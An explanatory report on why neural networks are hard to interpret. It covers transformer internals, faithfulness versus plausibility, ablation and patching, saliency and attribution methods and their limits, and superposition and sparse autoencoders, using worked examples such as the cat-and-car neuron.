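# Why modern neural networks are hard to explain: tracing what drives an output, and keeping explanations both faithful and readable

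## What counts as an explanation of a network's output

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained this way, and the largest have many billions of weights. Training produces a working model but no explanation of how it works. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation, and its mechanistic branch looks for it in the model's internal computation.

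Anyone with a copy of a model can read every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic. It is much harder to explain why a given input led to a given output in terms that another person could follow and check.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given the prompt "Mrs Patel met the builder. Later that day Mrs", a competent model should continue with "Patel".

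The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (suppose each name here is a single token). A lookup table gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. From then on, every position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. A layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Much of the vocabulary for this description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

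Two kinds of sublayer alternate. Attention sublayers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and each head has two separable jobs, choosing which positions to read and choosing what to copy from them. To choose the positions, the head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and each earlier one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. To choose what to copy, it computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's stream. In the example, a head at the final "Mrs" might put most of its weight on "Patel", because that token followed "Mrs" earlier, and copy the name. This requires an earlier head to have recorded, at the position of "Patel", that the previous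 token was "Mrs".

The other kind of sublayer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and contains the network's neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function (a simple version replaces negative values with zero) and outputs a single number. That number scales a fixed vector, which is added to the stream along with those of the layer's other neurons.

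Before a sublayer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one contribution depends on all the others.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final position's vector again and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities. Explaining the output "Patel" means saying what made its logit high, or at least higher than those of competing tokens.

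### Why access to every number is not enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers can measure networks exactly and repeat experiments perfectly, yet still not understand them. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the implementation that carries the algorithm out. Researchers know a neural network's implementation essentially in full, down to the matrix multiplications, but usually do not know its algorithm. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about training, where nothing is hidden and the obstacle is complexity.

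The number of routes from input to output gives some idea of a network's complexity. Each sublayer adds its output to the stream without removing what is already there, so information can either go through the sublayer or skip it. A model with 18 blocks, each made of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP, has 36 sublayers and therefore 2^36 routes, or about 69 billion.

The number of routes depends on how the sublayers are arranged. In Zhao's simplified equation, the attention and MLP of a block take the same vector as input, so no route can pass through both, and the total drops to 3^18, about 387 million. In models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so the larger formula applies. Even the larger formula undercounts the routes, because it treats all the heads of an attention sublayer as a single step and ignores which positions they read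 from.

None of this means that the model performs 69 billion separate calculations. It runs 36 sublayers in order, and most of the routes may carry next to nothing. The deeper problem is that the routes do not simply add up. Consider a stream value x and two sublayers, f and then g. The result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

If g were linear, the last term, g(x + f(x)), would split into g(x) + g(f(x)), giving a sum of four terms, one for each route. But suppose that g outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise, and that x and f(x) both equal 1. Then g outputs 1 when it receives both contributions and 0 when it receives only one. Even though the arithmetic is completely known, it does not determine how much of that 1 came from each route.

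Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) argue in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that a copy of all the model's weights, offered as an explanation, would be perfectly accurate but satisfy no audience.

### Faithfulness, legibility and plausibility

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) argues that the word "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas, which causes part of the confusion about explanations. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution. A model may also be called interpretable because it comes with post hoc explanations, given after the fact, which can be useful without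 showing how the model works but can also mislead. A linear model with a great many inputs can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network, so these properties do not rank models in a single order. Lipton advised people who call a model interpretable to specify which sense they mean. A large language model is not simulatable, so most mechanistic work in effect depends on some form of decomposability being possible.

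Three narrower terms are more useful: faithfulness, plausibility and legibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on keeping these two apart and listed readability as a further quality. Legibility is the degree to which a person can read an explanation, hold it in mind and check it. Lyu and colleagues treat understandability as part of plausibility, but an explanation can be easy to understand without being plausible. For example, "The model judged this film review by its commas" is easy to read, and few people would believe it, but it might still be true. As Lyu and colleagues point out, an explanation that looks wrong may be unfaithful, or it may correctly describe a model that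 reasons in an odd way.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show how a plausible explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. A system highlights the words that supposedly drove each of a model's answers. It picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. The highlights are useful, but they don't show how the model reached any answer. A judge who relied on such explanations to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be badly misled. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, that false but convincing explanations produce unsupported confidence.

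Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation does not match the model. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and between regions of the input space.

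Some researchers think the only safe course is to build models whose structure is itself the explanation. Madsen and colleagues report few successes with this approach, partly because such models often contain ordinary opaque components alongside the readable ones. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test. For example, researchers once called attention weights inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on this.

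### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. How explanatorily faithful it is over a set of inputs depends on how close the intermediate values it predicts at each layer are to the model's own.

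Two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs agree for every n, so each is a perfect account of the other's behaviour but a wrong account of how the other works. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

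Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the distinction but criticize layer-by-layer matching because layers are an implementation choice. Designers can sometimes combine a computation that spans several layers into a single layer, and some mechanisms in real models span many layers. An explanation whose steps match the layers may therefore divide the computation in the wrong places.

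Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output on one input, such as why the model wrote "Patel" in a particular sentence. A global explanation covers a behaviour across many inputs, such as how the model completes repeated names. Much published work falls between the two, covering one family of similar prompts. Zhao treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a set of examples, so an account of name-copying in one kind of sentence does not automatically extend to another kind, let alone to factual questions.

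### Testing an explanation by changing the model

Experiments on the model can provide evidence of faithfulness, even though human ratings cannot establish it. In an intervention, researchers change an internal value and record the effect on the output. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If a head copies the name "Patel" to the end of the prompt, ablating it should lower the logit for "Patel".

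Patching swaps in a value from another run. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt (the clean run) and on a version that says "Mrs Jones" at the start (the corrupted run), and measures the logit for "Patel" minus the logit for "Jones". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is 4 on the clean run and −4 on the corrupted one. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run but inserts, at one layer and one position, the residual stream from the clean run. If the difference rises to 3, the patch has recovered

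(3 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.875

of the gap. Patching the name's position before the first layer recovers everything, trivially, because it amounts to retyping the name. The informative part comes higher up. At some layer the patch stops working at the name's position and starts working at the final "Mrs". Somewhere between, attention has carried the name across, and ablating the heads in those layers one by one helps to show which of them did it.

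Zhao warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single patching result. A patch can succeed even if the patched value is only one of several causes, and it can fail even if the value matters, because another part of the network may have the same effect. The inserted value may also be inconsistent with the activations around it and put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. The evidence is stronger when ablation and patching support the same conclusion and the effect also appears on new prompts.

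### Three sources of difficulty

Tracing what drives an output is hard because contributions interact. Normalisation, attention weights and neurons all respond to sums of many inputs, so the effect of one part depends on the others. The explanation also depends on which outputs are compared, because the reasons for "Patel" over "Jones" may differ from the reasons for "Patel" over "Smith". Which parts to trace is also unsettled. Single neurons, the obvious choice, will often be the wrong units if superposition is common. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

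More faithful explanations also tend to be harder to read. Gauderis and colleagues treat the search for an explanation as finding the least complex account that stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. In their framework, whatever a short explanation omits must be supplied as extra information to correct it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), propose comparing explanations on a curve of accuracy against simplicity, but they concede that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. The trade-off need not be steep, since a network that had learned a simple rule could have an explanation both short and faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without arguing for it, that humans can understand most of what matters in neural networks' behaviour.

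Abstraction, the step from one example to a broad behaviour, also makes explanation harder. An attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others on one prompt, may be correct for that prompt without explaining what happens on another. A general account has to use terms such as "a repeated surname", which appear nowhere in the weights, and researchers have to show that the same mechanism is at work each time the term applies. *Evaluating Explanations* observes that most current methods do not try to explain many phenomena with the same building blocks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry that correct low-level accounts may not combine into high-level ones, much as it is unclear whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics.

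On a demanding view, an account counts as an explanation only if it is faithful, readable and general. Gauderis and colleagues come close to this view by requiring explanations to be faithful, concise and compositional. An explanation is compositional if people can describe each part separately and the parts together give the behaviour of the whole. Others think the standard should depend on how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg want a way to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a practical purpose, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right precision depends on what the reader intends to do. A coarse account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while guaranteeing something about a safety-critical system may require a far more precise one.

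## Saliency maps: dividing credit for an output among its inputs

A saliency map is a local explanation in the form of a picture. A program scores how much each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, contributed to one output, and displays the scores as colours. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map might show the beak and wing in bright red. Most people can read such a map at a glance. Its faithfulness is harder to judge, partly because "contribution" has several reasonable definitions that give different scores for the same output.

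### Four definitions of contribution

Suppose a model adds two inputs and caps the total at 1, so f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2). When both inputs equal 1, the output is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that behaves this way to show how two common methods of assigning credit give neither input any credit.

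One of those methods is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the other stays fixed. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the cut-off, so a tiny change to either input doesn't change the output, and both gradients are 0.

The other is leave-one-out, which replaces one input with a neutral value and records how far the output falls. The neutral values make up the baseline, which for images is often all black. With a baseline of (0, 0), the score for x1 is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and x2 also scores 0.

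Shapley values come from game theory. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and measures how much the output rises at each step. It then averages each input's rise over every possible order. Whichever of x1 and x2 is switched first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to their actual values x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

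IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the example, the line passes through the points (α, α). The gradient for each input is 1 until the sum reaches the cut-off at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. The integral is 0.5, so each input again gets 0.5.

All of these answers are calculated correctly. Removing one input changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the output, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. But the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1, so scores that divide up that rise must add up to 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness.

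These two methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), again with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x1, because it is the smaller input at every point on the line. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues invented integrated gradients, but they call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

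| Method | min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Would a tiny change to this input change the output? |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Would the output change if only this input were missing? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much does this input add on average if the inputs arrive in random order? |
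| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | How much of the rise came through this input as all of them grew together? |

The credit each input gets also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example were (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output would already be 1 at the baseline, and every method would give both inputs 0. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking what the output should be compared with. They used black for images of handwritten digits, where black is the background. For DNA sequences they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

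The amount of computation also affects the choice of method. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs and 10,000! possible orders, so Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample of orders. Integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 passes through the network. Estimating Shapley values also involves many partly blanked images unlike any in the network's training data.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, and researchers should instead report the assumptions behind each map. This is a good response to the objection that attribution methods contradict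 one another, but it does not justify using a method whose maps barely depend on the model.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for that kind of failure in image classifiers. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the training set, scoring above 95%, but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

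The maps from plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps as before. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model.

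In an integrated gradients map of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, so pixels that had counted for the label could now count against it. The outline survives because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0, and the object's shape stays visible even if the gradients are noise. A viewer who looks only at the outline could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

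*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the best reply to these tests, showed that their results depend on the images. When an ordinary photograph has one prominent object, a map may have little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are. The researchers therefore built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. But it remains true that, on ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation could not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

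### Predicting behaviour from the scores

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that a popular family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

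The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image, for instance, is far from most photographs.
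- The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

A model with one input shows why the scores are uninformative. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of the function's values in between. Suppose one model computes f(x) = x, and another rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Both models get an attribution of 1, so the attribution can't distinguish them, even though raising the input slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

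Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this construction, showing that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the family has both. If a rule guesses a model's behaviour from its score, its rate of correctly detecting the behaviour and its rate of correctly ruling it out, each measured on the model where that rate is lowest, add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

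This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied individual inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, plain gradients did much better, and so did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered inputs. No method did much better than guessing on the images.

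Several approaches remain possible despite the theorem. The gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change, and most methods work if the model is linear. Researchers can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would reveal whether a model reacts to a set of 10 pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

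Another option is to score groups of inputs instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but it also proves a positive result for grouped scores. In the min(x1, x2) example, giving the pair a joint score of 1 avoids having to split it, though someone still has to decide which inputs belong together.

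### Simpler maps and the raw gradient

The plain gradient does fairly well on these tests, but its maps are hard to read because they often look like television static. Many popular methods smooth them. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (ICCV 2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues tried to measure what is lost by smoothing.

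They measure a map's complexity by breaking it down into spatial frequencies, which are low for broad patches of colour and high for changes from one pixel to the next. The expected frequency is the average of these, weighted by how strongly each appears in the map, and a lower value means a simpler map. To measure faithfulness, they treat a smoothed map as an explanation of a smoother stand-in for the network. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the network's gradients and the stand-in's, summed over the data. The stand-in is usually unavailable, so they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency relative to the raw gradient.

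On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.263 on the study's scale. SmoothGrad lowered it slightly, to 0.247, and Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.133, a gap of 0.130 and by far the largest. Guided backpropagation raised it to 0.294, making the map more complex. All the gaps were smaller on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kinds of layers as a language model, where Grad-CAM's was 0.041.

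The trade-off is partly built into how the study measures the gap. The study counts any drop in complexity as an equal loss of faithfulness, and it defines the raw gradient as perfectly faithful, even where the gradient gives 0 to both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2). The estimate also ignores position, so if a method moved every highlight to the other side of the image without changing its texture, the estimated gap would be zero. The measurements therefore show how much each method smooths, and the study's mathematical argument links heavy smoothing to a larger true gap, but neither independently tests whether a map highlights the right pixels.

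Much of the static comes from the network itself. Most image networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, and its sharp corner makes the gradients jump. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with a rounded version of ReLU on a small set of photographs, and the raw gradient's expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202. That is simpler than what SmoothGrad produced on the ordinary network (0.286), and there is no gap. Developers who choose the rounded version can therefore get simpler maps without smoothing them afterwards, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

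### Finding a planted cause

Researchers can more easily test whether a map highlights the right pixels if they already know what caused the output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues used networks with trojans, meaning that adding a small patch to any image makes the network give a particular wrong label. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with these patches and compared the maps with the patches' true positions.

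Most methods did poorly, and only occlusion, a form of leave-one-out that covers one patch of the image at a time, consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including plain gradients, LIME and an estimate of Shapley values, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion's success makes sense because a trojan is one compact cause, and covering it removes the effect. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together. Redundant causes, like the two inputs in min(1, x1 + x2), are an extreme case of features acting together.

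A highlight in the right place may still reveal little about what the network is using. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, notes that a highlight on the T-wave (one of the bumps in each heartbeat's trace) could refer to the wave's height, shape or timing. It also found that networks trained on the same data from different random starting points produced maps with a correlation of only 0.52. Each map may still be faithful to its own network, since equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the signal, but the low correlation makes a single network's map a poor guide to heart disease.

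Suppressor variables cause a similar confusion between the model and the world. These are inputs that have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel out noise. For example, a model might estimate heart rate from a noisy sensor by subtracting the reading of a second sensor that records only the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give such inputs some importance. This is faithful to the model, which does use the second sensor, but it would mislead a doctor who read the map as a list of symptoms.

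### Attribution in language models

The same methods work on text, with tokens in place of pixels, but text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel. Researchers often test attributions by deleting tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two such tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. One blanks out the tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the output falls. The other keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the probability remains.

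Both tests have the weaknesses of leave-one-out. If a fact appears twice in a prompt, blanking out one mention may change nothing, even if the method correctly ranked that mention first. Blanked-out text is also unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images in 2017, noting that a score may fall only because the network was never trained on such an input.

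*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found another flaw in tests that remove tokens partially, in proportion to their scores. A method can do well on these tests just because its scores leave more of the text in place. The paper proposes adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. With that correction, some methods found a compact set of tokens that was enough to support the output, some found broader evidence, and some spread importance over nearly everything.

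When a language model writes a long answer, a word in the prompt can affect the conclusion through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, a method that follows influence through the generated text. Its graphs connect tokens, whereas the attribution graphs later in this report connect internal features. The study applied CAGE to five existing attribution methods, on two models and two datasets, with two deletion-based measures of faithfulness. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%, and by an average of 16% on a set of maths problems. The consistency is impressive, but every comparison relied on altered prompts of a kind that may never have appeared in the models' training data.

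*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to remove that doubt by changing how the model is trained. It calls an attribution faithful if the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if those interventions are valid tests of the model. Gradients fail the first requirement because sensitivity to a tiny change does not predict the effect of removing a whole token. Deletion methods fail the second because the model was not trained on text with gaps. Including text with masked tokens in training makes masking a valid test. As with the rounded ReLU, this only helps people who control how the model is trained.

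## The cat-and-car neuron: which parts of a network have a meaning

A saliency map divides credit for an output among pixels or words, which readers can recognise. Explaining the computation between input and output requires dividing credit among the network's internal parts, which have no labels. Neurons are the obvious parts to choose. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a surname, listing the neurons active on an input would be a good start on an explanation.

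For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons were the wrong parts of a network to study. They most often cited a single neuron in an image classifier as an example.

### Two readings of neuron 4e:55

InceptionV1 is a network that Google built in 2014 to label photographs. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, argued for studying networks neuron by neuron and presented 4e:55 as an awkward case. The paper called the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The researchers considered whether it was detecting some property that cats and cars share, and decided that it was not. When they generated synthetic images to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, they saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and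 shiny car fronts.

Polysemantic neurons make an output harder to trace. You can't tell from 4e:55's activity alone whether the network detected a cat or a car, so you also have to look at the activity of many other neurons at the same time.

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis. He argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. The essay is on the site of his employer, Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes at length the passage in which Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of cat and car images and asking, for the first time, what one thing they might all be. He decided that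 4e:55 was a V-shape neuron, because a cat's face tapers to the chin and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle.

It is easy to find something in common between any two pictures after the fact, so images for which "V shape" and "cat or car" predict different responses are more useful evidence. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not respond to a snail's shell or, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, to a Dobermann's face. Round shapes reduce its activity. Only "V shape" fits all these cases, although the furry legs in the 2020 account are a less obvious fit.

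Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects only V shapes. One could test the two claims by comparing the neuron's response to a bare V-shaped outline with its response to a cat's face of the same shape. If the face produced a much stronger response, features such as fur and whiskers would also be contributing.

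### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

The 2020 reading mattered because it came with a theory of why such neurons exist, called superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues developed the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks that had to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more features than they had numbers, but made occasional errors in reconstruction.

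The smallest example needs three features and two neurons. Treat the two neurons' outputs as coordinates in a plane, and give the features three directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores a set of active features by adding their directions together. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

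| Active features | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, with 2 at half strength | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, replacing negative readings with zero gives exactly the right answer. When two are active at full strength, the readings still identify them, but each active feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If the second is only half as strong as the first, its reading drops to 0 and it can't be detected. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

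How well this works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, so adding the third rarely causes confusion. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the confusion with two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" active together could be confused with "apple".

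This arrangement produces polysemantic neurons. The first neuron's output is 1, −0.5 or −0.5 for the three features, and the second neuron's is 0, 0.87 or −0.87, so neither neuron corresponds to any one feature. On this theory, the features that share a neuron need not be related in meaning. A network might put cats and cars on the same neuron only because few photographs show both close up. The features would still exist as directions across many neurons, and researchers would have to find those directions before they could explain the network.

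By 2023 there was some evidence of superposition in real language models. Researchers who trained small classifiers to pick out features from a few neurons at a time found clean examples of it, though they also found neurons with a single clear meaning. In a small language model at Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Sparse autoencoders and the part they miss

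A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the hidden directions. It is a second network, trained on the first network's activations. Given an activation vector x, it computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary, usually much larger than the number of entries in x, and sets negative strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. In the classic version, training minimises

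‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how heavily to penalise using features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using as few features as possible, which helps keep the result readable. A person or another model then looks at what activates each feature and gives it a name.

This produces features not found in single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that contains 4e:55. Earlier work had found neurons that detect curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoders found detectors for some of those angles.

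The two terms of the formula can also make the dictionary differ from the features that the model uses. Suppose that features 1 and 2 from the three-direction example often occur together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An autoencoder that uses both features to represent this sum has a penalty of 2λ. If its dictionary has room for a fourth direction, it can add one that matches the sum and rebuild the vector just as accurately with a penalty of only λ. The dictionary then contains a feature that the original network never stored separately.

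Sparse autoencoders also fail to rebuild part of the activations. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (c. 2024) estimated the effect by replacing a language model's original activations with the rebuilt ones. The model then usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was with one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit through several layers would require several. Bushnaq thought researchers had underrated the problem because they reported losses on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power to achieve. An autoencoder's dictionary could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. These estimates are old and rely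 on extrapolated training curves, but an explanation written in dictionary features still leaves out whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used an automated procedure to describe each feature and score how well the description predicted its activity. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activations with similar accuracy. This is another reason for caution, and it resembles what Adebayo and colleagues found when they ran a similar test on saliency maps.

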